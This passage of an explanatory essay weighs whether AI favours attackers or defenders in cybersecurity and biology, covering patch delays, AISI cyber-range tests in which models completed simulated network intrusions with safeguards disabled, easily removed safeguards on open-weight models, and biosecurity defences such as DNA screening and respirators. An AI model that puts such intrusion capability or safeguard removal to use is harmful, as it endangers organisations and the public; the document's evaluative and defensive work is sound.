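Some machines were too old to have received the patch. Microsoft had ended general support for Windows XP in 2014, and it released an emergency patch for XP only after WannaCry had started spreading. Six weeks later, another program, NotPetya, exploited the same flaw.

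| Period | Why attackers have time | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the maker knows | Nobody is working on a fix | More searching, and prompt reports from whoever finds the flaw |
| From report to patch | The maker has to write and test the fix | Better tools for repairing code |
| From patch to installation | Customers test the patch, postpone it or overlook a machine | Automatic updates and a complete list of machines |
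| After support ends | No further patches are coming | Replacing the machine or disconnecting it |

Writing a fix is seldom the slowest part. Getting it installed can take far longer, especially when one product contains another. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches other companies' software for flaws, says makers met its deadline, normally 90 days, for 96.9% of the flaws it reported. After the Heartbleed flaw was discovered in encryption software, website operators could update their copies quickly. Owners of industrial control systems that contained the same software had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to rebuild and test its product, and they never got a fix if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

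Even a company that responds quickly can miss a vulnerable system. In March 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax learned of a serious flaw in software it used for its websites. Its staff patched the software within days but overlooked one application in an old part of the network. Attackers broke in through that application in May and went unnoticed until late July, after taking records on about 148 million Americans. Years earlier, an internal audit had recommended automatic patching and a full inventory of the company's systems, but Equifax had done neither.

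### A patch also informs attackers

A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so anyone who compares the old and new versions can learn roughly where the flaw was. Turning that knowledge into a working attack used to take considerable skill and time, and many attacks began only after a researcher had published a demonstration. AI has made this step much faster. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* reports that one of its authors exploited several serious flaws within hours, using an AI model, the published descriptions of the flaws and the public record of code changes.

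A patch can also suggest where to find similar flaws. In 2025, Microsoft patched a flaw in its file-sharing software, SharePoint. Nobody was known to have exploited that flaw, but within days of the patch, Chinese state hackers were attacking through a related one that Microsoft had not yet patched.

When attackers turn patches into attacks faster, many more machines can be exposed, even if defenders patch as quickly as before. Suppose the number of unpatched machines halves every 30 days. If attackers need 30 days to turn a patch into an attack, half the machines are still unpatched when the attack is ready. If they need one day, about 98% are. To get back to half, defenders would have to patch thirty times faster.

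Finding more flaws does not solve this problem, because attackers can exploit each flaw before users install the patch. The Record reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned of a "patch wave", in which people discover flaws faster than most organisations can fix them. A company cannot send a patch to millions of customers without attackers getting it too, however skilled its staff are, so this part of the attackers' advantage is structural. Automatic updates can make it small for a web browser, but they help much less with equipment whose owner cannot risk an untested change.

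### Organisations that adopt defences late

Most organisations fall well short of the security they could achieve. A UK government survey cited in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password to log in, and only 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

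Neglecting security in this way can be a reasonable gamble while skilled attackers are scarce, but it becomes a worse one if AI makes attacks cheaper. A company that has never suffered a serious attack also sees little reason to spend more on security.

Companies tend to spend more on security after a damaging attack. But if many companies suffer attacks at once, they will compete for the same few specialists, and modernising an old network can take years even with enough staff. AI could help by keeping an up-to-date inventory of machines and software, which might have revealed the server that Equifax missed. Every company's network is different, though, so adapting such a tool to each one takes time and money.

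A defender with the same skill and money as its attackers could avoid most of these failures, so they do not give attackers a structural advantage. The failures may still last a long time, because a company that saves money on security doesn't bear all the losses from a breach. When attackers stole records from Equifax, the people described in them faced a risk of identity theft.

### Why defenders give AI less freedom

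In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports a different argument, made by Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture. An attacker's software gets a clear signal when an exploit works, and automated tools handle tasks like that well. Defensive work often has no such signal. It also takes place on systems that people are using, so a mistaken change to a firewall can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. Chismon observed that some directors would see little difference between a botched defence and an attack. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

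Suppose an attacker and a defender each run an AI agent that takes 1,000 actions a day. The attacker needs only one of those actions to get in, but the defender may switch its agent off if even one action shuts down the company's sales system.

The risk of arrest constrains some attackers. In response to the warning reported in Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that a careless AI agent can expose its operator to arrest. An engineer whose agent breaks a company's network usually risks no more than discipline or a lawsuit. The risk of arrest matters much less to criminals protected by their government than to those the police can reach.

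Chismon's asymmetry would persist even between equally skilled and well-funded sides, because only the defender has to keep the system running. It is therefore a better candidate for a structural advantage than late patching. Its size depends on how many defensive actions are risky and hard to undo. Krell suggests that companies approve classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance. Chismon also recommends starting with low-risk tasks, such as summarising reports of new threats, and wants research into how to prove that an action is safe. He says organisations cannot yet rely on autonomous defence and should keep improving their security in the traditional way.

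### Stolen passwords and deceived staff

An intruder who logs in with a stolen password may look like an ordinary employee. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the NCSC found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with an attack on a public-facing application, phishing (tricking someone into revealing a password or opening a harmful file), misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a remote access service. Phishing and account misuse don't require a software flaw, although ITPro does not give their separate shares.

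AI systems have also got in this way. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from several companies reached real systems during security tests, mostly through basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Two-factor authentication makes a stolen password much less useful, and limiting what each account can do reduces the damage if an intruder takes one over.

### Delays inside the network

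Once intruders are inside a network, they are working in an environment the defender controls. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* describes how the defender can record almost any activity on the network and slow down whatever looks suspicious. Many systems already lock an account after too many wrong passwords. Similarly, a company could require a person to approve large file transfers or the encryption of a whole disk. If an intruder needs two hours to encrypt a company's files and the staff need six hours to notice, the files are encrypted before anyone can respond. If the system makes encryption five times slower, it takes ten hours, and the staff have four hours to stop it after they notice.

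The defender can also run powerful AI models on its own computers. To run such models, an intruder has to use the victim's machines or exchange data with a computer elsewhere, and either could reveal the intrusion. For example, a defender can easily scan a gigabyte of software for flaws, but an intruder might trigger an alarm by trying to scan it or copy it out.

However, a defender has to use its position. Rob Joyce, who then led the NSA's hacking team, said in 2016 that his team took the time to know a network better than the people who designed and protected it. Equifax, for example, did not know what software it was running. Delays also inconvenience employees, and a company under commercial pressure may remove those delays.

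CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Lohn works, concludes that defenders could gain more from AI than attackers do by imposing delays and friction, but that this is far from guaranteed. It depends on AI doing defensive work reliably and on defenders keeping up with new flaws and methods of attack.

### Has the contest stayed in balance?

*The Digital Security Equilibrium*, an essay from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, argues that neither attackers nor defenders have ever gained comprehensive superiority. Both use the same tools. For example, both scan the internet for unpatched machines, and the outcome depends on who finds them first and whether the owners respond to warnings. According to the essay, this balance should hold under AI if defenders keep pace. Losses are heavy even in this stable state. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) estimates that malicious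 activity costs UK organisations almost $20 billion a year, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Chefe da NCSC do Reino Unido afirma que o país enfrentará ataques*.

In September 2026, the evidence seemed to support the essay. Software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but Martin reported that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

By November, the NCSC had reported a significant increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Attackers were combining software made for security testing with cheap AI models that anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to other models. They had broken into some systems and knocked some services offline. None of the flaws they exploited was new, but the attacks were now faster and more persistent,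 at little cost. In December, Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions had been down for days after an AI-powered hack.

These reports fit the warning about late-adopting organisations better than the fear of an endless supply of zero-days. They do not show that the balance between attack and defence has collapsed, because they cover only a few months in one country, and AI-assisted attacks may partly replace manual attacks that would otherwise have happened. The NCSC's latest annual count, of 80 nationally significant incidents, ended in August, which is too early to settle whether it has. But the quiet summer was weaker evidence of stability than it seemed, since attackers may have needed time to adopt the new tools.

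### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can break into simulated networks, called "cyber ranges", without human help. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Mythos also completed a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts.

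These ranges contained routes that AISI had planted for an attacker to find. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. An attacker had to gain administrative control of the research section of a fictional company's network, and AISI did not expect any model released in 2026 to succeed. In December 2026, AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

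The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse, and a setup error let them reach internal services directly, when they should have had to break through other machines first. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to them.

A range without active defenders can show that a model can follow an attack route to the end, but not whether anyone would have stopped it on the way. If a security team had a 10% chance of noticing and expelling the intruder in each hour, a 42.6-hour run would escape detection about 1% of the time and a 15.4-hour run about 20%. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, at 5 hours and 18 minutes, would escape about 57% of the time. A faster attacker can therefore defeat the same team much more often, even if it is no better at hiding. However, a model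 that had to avoid detection might work more slowly, and the team could learn from each attempt it caught.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result neither proves that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation nor shows that it could evade a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Small organisations often have nobody watching at night, so the test's lack of a security team makes it more realistic for them. Haigh advised organisations to deal with flaws within hours and to disconnect old systems they cannot patch or monitor.

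### From a cyberattack to mass casualties

A cyberattack can kill people by disrupting something physical they depend on. The clearest evidence so far comes from hospitals. Criminals often attack them with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. A University of Minnesota study cited by the Blavatnik School of Government estimated that from 2016 to 2021 such attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients covered by Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. The full toll was higher if patients outside Medicare also died, but it is hard to measure because those who died were already ill.

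An attack on electricity could affect far more people at once. Folha de Pernambuco reports that the UK and EU states blame Russia's security service for an attack on Poland's grid in December 2025 that could have left 500,000 people without power. A blackout of a few hours would probably kill few people, because hospitals have generators, but one lasting weeks could stop heating, water pumps and fuel deliveries. Computers also control dams and floodgates, where an attacker might do harm more quickly.

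Shared suppliers can turn one break-in into thousands. In June 2017, Russian hackers put the NotPetya malware into an update for an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used. It spread through the companies' internal networks to offices around the world, using the Windows flaw that WannaCry had exploited and passwords taken from infected machines. The passwords let it reach even computers that had the patch. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. The Blavatnik School of Government puts the combined economic harm from NotPetya and WannaCry at more than $10 billion. Automatic updates shorten the delay in patching, but an attacker who takes control of them can reach every customer at once.

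Yet neither attack caused known mass casualties, partly because people can usually take over when computers fail. In August 2023, an accidental failure of Britain's air traffic control system led to mass cancellations, but the planes already in the air landed safely with backup communications and manual flying. Trains should stop when their signals fail. To kill on a large scale, an attacker would have to defeat such safeguards in many places and keep services down until emergency supplies ran out.

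This protection depends on design choices. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* gives the example of a self-driving car without a steering wheel, which nobody could drive manually after an attack. Even where manual controls remain, staff who never practise with them may forget how to use them.

Deaths have also been rare because the most destructive operations took skilled teams years to prepare, and most of those teams worked for states that had reason to fear retaliation. US officials believe China could launch devastating attacks on American infrastructure but is unlikely to do so outside a serious confrontation, most likely over Taiwan. The Blavatnik School of Government considers the spread of such capabilities the most worrying change, because terrorist groups may not share that restraint. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, AISI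 says that in 2027, models anyone can download may match the cyber capabilities seen in Zero Energy. Companies can refuse dangerous requests to models on their own servers, but they cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

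## Why might biology favour the attacker?

A cyberattack usually has to break something physical before anyone dies, and people can often take over by hand. A pathogen harms people directly and multiplies in each person it infects. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), quoted in *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance*, that biology favours the attacker. Biological agents spread by themselves, while defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people very quickly. He thought future technology might shift the balance toward defence, but until then he would rely mainly on preventing attacks.

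### Copying, patching and detection

Someone who releases a contagious pathogen has to cause only the first infections, because it then spreads without further effort from the attacker. Defenders have to make, ship and administer every dose of a vaccine. In mid-2021, when COVID-19 vaccination was at its fastest, health workers around the world gave about 40 million doses a day. At that rate, giving one dose to each of eight billion people would take 200 days. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, argues that self-replication amplifies the damage before anyone can put countermeasures in place.

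A pathogen's ability to copy itself helps the attacker only while the reproduction number is above 1, and vaccination can bring it below 1 without reaching everyone, as it has with measles. Infections then shrink exponentially, which helps the defender. At 0.8, each round of infections is a fifth smaller than the last, so after ten rounds only about a tenth as many people are catching the disease.

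Protecting a body also takes longer than protecting a computer. Once a software company has written a patch, it can copy it to millions of machines at almost no cost. A vaccine has to be designed, tested for safety, manufactured and then given to each person individually, and people may refuse it. The immune system usually needs a week or more to respond. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) argues that defenders need a deeper understanding of biology than attackers do, because life is harder to repair than to break. For example, a medicine has to be safe, while a weapon does not. Maersk could reinstall 45,000 PCs after NotPetya, but a patient can't be restored from a backup, and some viral diseases still have no cure.

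The immune system does give people a defence that most computers lack, because it can learn to fight a pathogen that no doctor has identified. This is why people survive most infections without medicine. An attacker would have to find a pathogen against which this defence is not enough.

Detection lags behind spread for several reasons. Infected people may pass on a disease before they feel ill, and their first symptoms may look like influenza. Each doctor sees only a few patients, and laboratories may not test for an unexpected pathogen. Nobody can record contacts between people as completely as a company can record activity on its network. RAND's *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* examines a "silent" pathogen that spreads widely before symptoms appear. A health system that waits for sick patients would discover such an outbreak only once it was very large.

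### A hundred days is twenty doublings

After COVID-19, governments and vaccine researchers adopted the 100 Days Mission, a goal of having a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. Suppose 1,000 people have been infected by the time the threat is recognised, and the total doubles every five days. In 100 days it would double 20 times, growing about 1.05 million-fold to 1.05 billion, or about one person in eight worldwide. Another 15 days at that rate would bring it to 8.4 billion, more than the world's population.

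No real epidemic follows the formula that far, because the virus runs out of people to infect, people start to avoid each other, and governments close schools or isolate patients. The table shows the effect of the doubling time. The last column shows the result if detection comes 30 days later and the infection keeps spreading at the same speed until then.

| Doubling time | Total infections on day 100 | Total if detection comes 30 days later |
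|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 1.05 billion | everyone who can catch it |
| 10 days | 1.02 million | 8.2 million |
| 14 days | 141,000 | 624,000 |
| 20 days | 32,000 | 91,000 |

If an outbreak starts with 1,000 cases and doubles every 5 days, about a billion people will have caught the disease by the time a vaccine arrives on day 100, compared with 141,000 if it doubles every 14 days. Slowing the spread can therefore do more than finishing the vaccine a little sooner. At the faster rate, having the vaccine in 80 days instead of 100 cuts the total sixteenfold, while lengthening the doubling time from 5 days to 14 cuts it more than seven-thousandfold.

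Early warning matters most for the fastest-spreading pathogens. In 30 days, infections grow 64-fold if they double every 5 days, but less than threefold if they double every 20.

### How COVID-19 compares

The virus that causes COVID-19 was probably spreading among people for several weeks before the World Health Organization learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Chinese scientists published its genome on 11 January 2020. Designing a vaccine took very little of the time that followed. The first volunteer received Moderna's candidate vaccine on 16 March, 65 days after the genome was published.

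Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December 2020, 326 days after the genome's release. By then, official counts had reached about 1.5 million deaths. It took until around the start of November 2021, eleven months later, for half of the world's people to receive at least one dose, and most people in the poorest countries were still waiting for theirs.

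In October 2020, the World Health Organization estimated that about 10% of the world's people had caught the COVID-19 virus. If 1,000 people had been infected by the end of 2019, that implies an average doubling time of about two weeks. In many places the virus at first spread much faster than that, and distancing, closures and caution did much to slow it. At a doubling time of five days, 326 days would allow 65 doublings, enough to infect everyone on Earth many times over.

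*The New Bioweapons* (Brent, McKelvey and Matheny, 2024) reports that more than a billion people in China caught COVID-19 in about six weeks after the country ended its restrictions in late 2022. Most Chinese people had been vaccinated by then, and the variant killed a small share of those it infected. A more lethal pathogen spreading at that speed would leave no time to develop a vaccine.

A Covid-19 vaccine authorised 100 days after the genome's release would have been available on 20 April 2020, when the official death toll was below 200,000. If factories had been ready to supply it, most of the millions who died later could have had some protection. The attacker's advantage in timing was large in 2020, but much of it came from long trials and scarce manufacturing capacity, both of which governments can change.

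### RAND's five comparisons

Casey Aveggio and three colleagues at RAND compared attackers and defenders more widely in *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025). They found five asymmetries, four of which favoured attackers, according to Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025).

| What they compared | Attackers | Defenders | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A released pathogen multiplies and spreads by itself | Vaccines and treatments need discovery, testing, approval, production and delivery | Attackers |
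| Cost | An agent might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars | Doses, stockpiles and staff cost billions, and the costs continue | Attackers |
| Range of threats | They choose one pathogen, a time and a place | They must prepare for more than 1,500 known human pathogens and for altered ones | Attackers |
| Tolerance for failure | They can fail and try again | One failure could lead to a global catastrophe | Attackers |
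| Tools and knowledge | They have to work in secret | They have more money, better facilities and open science | Defenders, for now |

RAND concluded that biology currently gives attackers a distinct advantage, and that the defenders' one advantage may shrink as technology becomes easier to obtain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that biosecurity currently favours offence, but it relies on the RAND study, so it is not independent confirmation. It adds that AI may tilt the balance further towards attackers, and warns that AI research intended for defence can also help them.

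The four-to-one score does not measure the size of the advantage, because the five comparisons are qualitative and overlap, and nobody has worked out how much each should count. Speed is the best supported, because the arithmetic follows from how infections spread. The cost comparison is weaker, because it sets the price of one weapon against spending that protects people from many threats, including natural diseases that kill every year. In the blog post *The Defender's Advantage*, aghuff argues that a laboratory network or vaccine factory helps against every future threat, while an attacker has to start each plot from the beginning. The post gives about 76% confidence that synthetic biology favours defenders if governments fund and govern it properly. That figure is one writer's judgement, but the point about reusable investments is sound.

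The argument that attackers can fail many times but defenders cannot fail once resembles the claim in computer security that an attacker needs only one way in, and the same reply applies. A failed plot can reveal the people behind it or infect them. Defenders who fail to prevent a release may still contain the outbreak, as health workers have contained many natural ones. Attackers have a much greater advantage when the pathogen is so contagious that the first outbreak defenders miss cannot be contained.

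### Why attacks are difficult

These asymmetries mostly describe what happens after a capable attacker has released a dangerous pathogen, and getting that far is hard. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, said in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that obtaining information from an AI model is "one small step" on a long path, with technical, operational and motivational barriers all along it.

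Suppose an attack has five difficult stages and a group has a 30% chance of completing each. Its chance of completing all five is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. If AI doubles the chance at one stage, the overall chance only doubles, to about 0.49%. If AI doubles it at every stage, the overall chance rises 32-fold, to about 7.8%. Guerra's remark is therefore much more reassuring about a model that mainly supplies information than about a system that could guide someone through the whole project.

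Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning people learn it by practice and cannot easily write it down. Money and scientific training do not guarantee it. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had both, but its attempts at biological attacks in the 1990s failed. AI models can supply some of this knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. But the test consisted of questions, and someone who receives a correct answer still has to carry it out.

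A contagious pathogen also threatens whoever releases it, and the more easily it spreads, the less an attacker can control where it goes. This deters most governments but not the attackers Wei Dai had in mind, who want to harm everybody, so the danger grows if such people gain the necessary skill.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best direct evidence on whether AI spreads that skill comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, gave one group internet access alone and the other internet access and AI models, and asked everyone to carry out a series of laboratory tasks. The main outcome was how many people completed the core sequence of tasks.

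In the AI group, 5.2% succeeded (four of 77 people), compared with 6.6% of the internet group (five of 76). The difference could easily be due to chance. Most novices in both groups failed, even though they had weeks to work and did not need to hide.

AI may still have helped the participants in the trial. There were so few successes that, by a simple estimate of the statistical uncertainty, AI could have nearly doubled the success rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the chance of success on a typical task or more than doubled it.

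The result also may not apply to current AI models, which have improved greatly since the trial ran in mid-2025. The participants were novices, and a trained biologist might get more out of the same model or need it less. The trial did not test whether AI makes someone more likely to attempt an attack, a possibility Guerra raises.

Tests of planning have given different results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which models without safeguards helped people substantially more than the internet alone did with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found little or no effect. The results are compatible if AI improves people's plans faster than their laboratory work. In that case, laboratory skill remains a barrier for now, but automated equipment could weaken that barrier even if people's skills don't improve.

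Companies also restrict what their models will explain, but people can avoid those restrictions by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Guerra's team tested several and found them comparable in capability to the leading models, with safeguards that were cheap and easy to remove. But she said that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

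### Checking orders for DNA

An attacker needs materials as well as knowledge, which gives defenders another chance to intervene. Companies that make DNA to order can check the customer and the requested sequence before they fill an order. The sequence check usually compares the order with known dangerous sequences, so, like any list of forbidden programs, it can miss something dangerous that doesn't closely resemble an entry.

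Wittmann and colleagues (2025) measured this weakness in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science*. Working only on computers, they used AI to design tens of thousands of altered versions of harmful proteins and ran them through four screening programs. The programs caught unaltered sequences well but missed many of the altered ones. Before publishing, the researchers told the people responsible for screening, and developers then improved the software. After these improvements, the programs caught on average about 97% of the versions judged most likely to keep their harmful function.

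This was a good result for defenders, because they found the gap before anyone was known to have used it, and the repairs covered whole families of sequences. But about 3% of the most worrying versions still got through. Nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many of those would have worked, and later design tools may find new gaps. The remaining 3% matters less if a refused order leads to an investigation. A strategy published in August by RAND (2026) recommends that companies and governments share warning signs, since events that look harmless separately may form a clear pattern together.

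Better screening software helps only where people use it, and Harvard's Belfer Center notes that American screening rules do not bind the whole private market. RAND expects controls on materials and information to work best against a lone person with little money or training. A state or a well-funded group can often get around them, and RAND would put more weight on making such attackers fear that investigators will identify them. It also warns that several of its measures would lose their effect if the United States acted alone.

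### Which advantages would last?

Pathogens copy themselves, which gives attackers an advantage however good the defenders are. A pathogen with a reproduction number above 1 spreads without further effort from the attacker, while defenders have to deliver most protection to each person separately. Defenders can't detect a pathogen until it is present, so some delay will remain between the first infection and its discovery. The attacker also chooses the pathogen, place and time.

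Preparation can shorten these delays. Trials can start sooner if researchers have already prepared vaccines for related pathogens, and factories can be kept ready between outbreaks. The Belfer Center describes outbreak detection in the United States as too reactive and most safeguards on leading AI models as voluntary. Neither problem is inherent to biology. Specialised AI tools for biology have even weaker protection. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, assessed 57 of the most advanced of these tools and classed 13 as a high priority for reducing risk. Many of the riskiest were fully open source. A separate survey, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found safeguards of any kind on only 3% of 375 such tools.

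The defenders' one advantage in RAND's comparison is that they have more skill and money than would-be attackers. If attackers caught up, that advantage would disappear, while the four asymmetries in the attackers' favour would remain. Successful attacks have been few partly because of this gap, which cheaper biotechnology and better AI could narrow. The gap may not close, because governments and industries can spend vastly more than a small group and can use the new tools too.

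Even the attacker's structural advantages have a limit, since a pathogen's ability to copy itself doesn't help the attacker when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Vaccines can reduce transmission to that level only after someone has identified the pathogen or correctly guessed it in advance. Clean air and respirators could start reducing transmission before anyone knows an outbreak has started.

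## Can defences that work against any pathogen remove that advantage?

A respirator filters airborne particles whether they carry influenza or a virus no laboratory has seen. In *The Four Pillars* (2025), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), argues that defences against a determined attacker have to work regardless of the pathogen. No list of possible pathogens can be complete, but every pathogen has to enter a body to do harm, and there are only a few ways in.

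### How far transmission has to fall

If a defence removes a fraction x of all transmission, the reproduction number falls from R to R × (1 − x). The outbreak shrinks when the result is below 1, so x must be greater than 1 − 1/R. For a disease with a reproduction number of 3, the defence must remove more than 67% of transmission. This threshold rises to 90% for a reproduction number of 10, and to 94% for measles, which has a reproduction number of 18.

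If air cleaning halves transmission and respirators remove 60% of the rest, 20% of transmission remains (0.5 × 0.4). A reproduction number of 3 would fall to 0.6 and the outbreak would die out, but a reproduction number of 10 would fall only to 2. Cases would still double with each round of infection, though five rounds would multiply them by 32 instead of 100,000. To stop the second outbreak with the same air cleaning, respirators would have to remove more than 80% of the remaining transmission.

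The calculation assumes that both defences work wherever people infect each other. Few people would wear a respirator at home. If 30% of transmission happens in homes with neither defence, the reproduction number falls from 3 to 1.32 (0.9 at home plus 0.42 elsewhere), so the outbreak keeps growing.

### Respirators

*The Four Pillars* compares several kinds of mask by protection factor. A factor of 100 means that one particle in 100 gets through.

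| Type | Protection factor | Price each |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | below 10 | $0.05–0.10 |
| Disposable N95 | 10–100 | $0.50–1 |
| Elastomeric half-mask | 100 to over 1,000 | $20–80 |
| Powered respirator, which blows filtered air to the face | about 10,000 | $600–2,500 |

Snyder-Beattie favours the elastomeric half-mask, a reusable rubber or silicone mask with replaceable filters. One set of filters can last six months in use, and the mask can be stored for ten to twenty years. Some models also filter the air the wearer breathes out, so if two people each wear one that lets through one particle in 100, only one in 10,000 passes between them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said this level of protection should stop even measles.

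Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimates in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that someone sharing a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to as many as 10,000 infectious units. A respirator that let through one in 10,000 would still admit about one infectious unit. Esvelt calls such estimates highly imprecise, and he would prefer an improved powered respirator that still works when someone wears it badly.

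For a whole population, the number of people who wear respirators matters more than the quality of the filter. If 60% of people wear a near-perfect respirator whenever they meet others and 40% never do, transmission falls by only about 60%, because the 40% can still infect each other.

Stocks are far below what either plan requires. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* counts about 50 million essential workers in the United States. In 2022 the national stockpile held about 540 million N95s, enough to give each of these workers one a day for less than eleven days. The Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024) recommended that the government start by buying 200,000 reusable respirators for about $10 million, or $50 each.

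Snyder-Beattie wants 30 million respirators for less than $500 million, which requires the price to fall below about $17 each. He is reasonably confident that it can reach $10. At $50 each, the respirators would cost $1.5 billion, which is still small relative to a national defence budget.

### Cleaning the air

Ventilation replaces the air in a room, and a portable cleaner filters it. Engineers measure both in equivalent air changes per hour, which is how many times an hour the equipment supplies a roomful of clean air. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) recommends equipment that provides 2.5 equivalent air changes per hour in every vital workplace, alongside respirators.

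If a room already has 2.5 air changes an hour, adding another 2.5 halves the concentration of airborne pathogens, and halving it again takes five more. Aircraft have over 20 air changes an hour. That rate would cut the room's original concentration by about 88%, but Esvelt notes that ventilating buildings at that rate is expensive and often noisy.

Halving the concentration of a pathogen in the air does not always halve the number of infections. In the Wells–Riley model, which Patel and colleagues use, the chance of infection is 1 − e^(−d), where d is the dose a person inhales. Halving a dose of 0.2 cuts the chance from 18% to about 10%, but halving a dose of 5 cuts it only from 99% to 92%. Air cleaning therefore helps most when people share a large room and least when someone is talking face to face with a patient.

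Ultraviolet light kills pathogens without moving the air. The engineer William Wells and his wife Mildred, a doctor, tested it in schools near Philadelphia, using lamps that shone across the upper part of classrooms. During a measles epidemic in 1941, about 13% of susceptible pupils in those classrooms caught the disease, compared with about 54% in classrooms without lamps. Later trials elsewhere found much smaller effects, possibly because children also infected each other on school buses and at home.

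Conventional germicidal lamps can burn skin and eyes, so they have to shine above people's heads. Far-ultraviolet light, with wavelengths of about 200 to 230 nanometres, could shine on people directly. Proteins absorb it so strongly that it barely penetrates the dead outer layer of the skin or the film of tears over the eye, but viruses and bacteria are too small to have such a protective layer.

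Esvelt reports that one to two millijoules of light per square centimetre kill about 90% of exposed pathogens. In 2022, an American guideline allowed skin to receive 478 millijoules per square centimetre a day. Spread over eight hours, that dose would kill 90% of the pathogens in a room's air every one to two minutes. An international guideline allowed 23 a day, which would take 20 to 40 minutes to achieve the same reduction. Neither is fast enough to protect two people in conversation, because breath can pass between them in about a second. Esvelt estimates that protecting them would take one millijoule per square centimetre per second, which over eight hours is 60 times the American limit. He suggests lamps that brighten only when someone speaks, coughs or sneezes.

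Far-ultraviolet lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square metres in 2022, or $1,000 to $2,000 per person if ten people work in that space. Esvelt estimates that common infectious diseases cost the United States about $2,000 per worker each year, so the lamps would have to prevent at least half of that loss to pay for themselves. He hoped that light-emitting diodes would be much cheaper, but their efficiency had to improve at least fiftyfold. When he wrote, no one had tested how far-ultraviolet light affects transmission between people. He proposed installing lamps at many workplaces, switching on a random half and comparing infections over a year.

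Snyder-Beattie also suggests using triethylene glycol vapour in an emergency, which would need no new factories. The chemical, already used to process natural gas, kills airborne pathogens as an invisible vapour, and people appear to be able to breathe it safely. Studies in the 1940s, some in military barracks, found up to a 10,000-fold reduction. He expects about a 30-fold reduction in ordinary buildings, where fresh air carries the vapour away, and wants more research on long-term exposure.

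### Early warning from sequencing

People put on respirators only once they know there is a threat. Metagenomic sequencing can reveal a pathogen nobody is looking for, because it reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for known diseases. Software then searches for sequences that become exponentially more common, as those of a spreading pathogen must.

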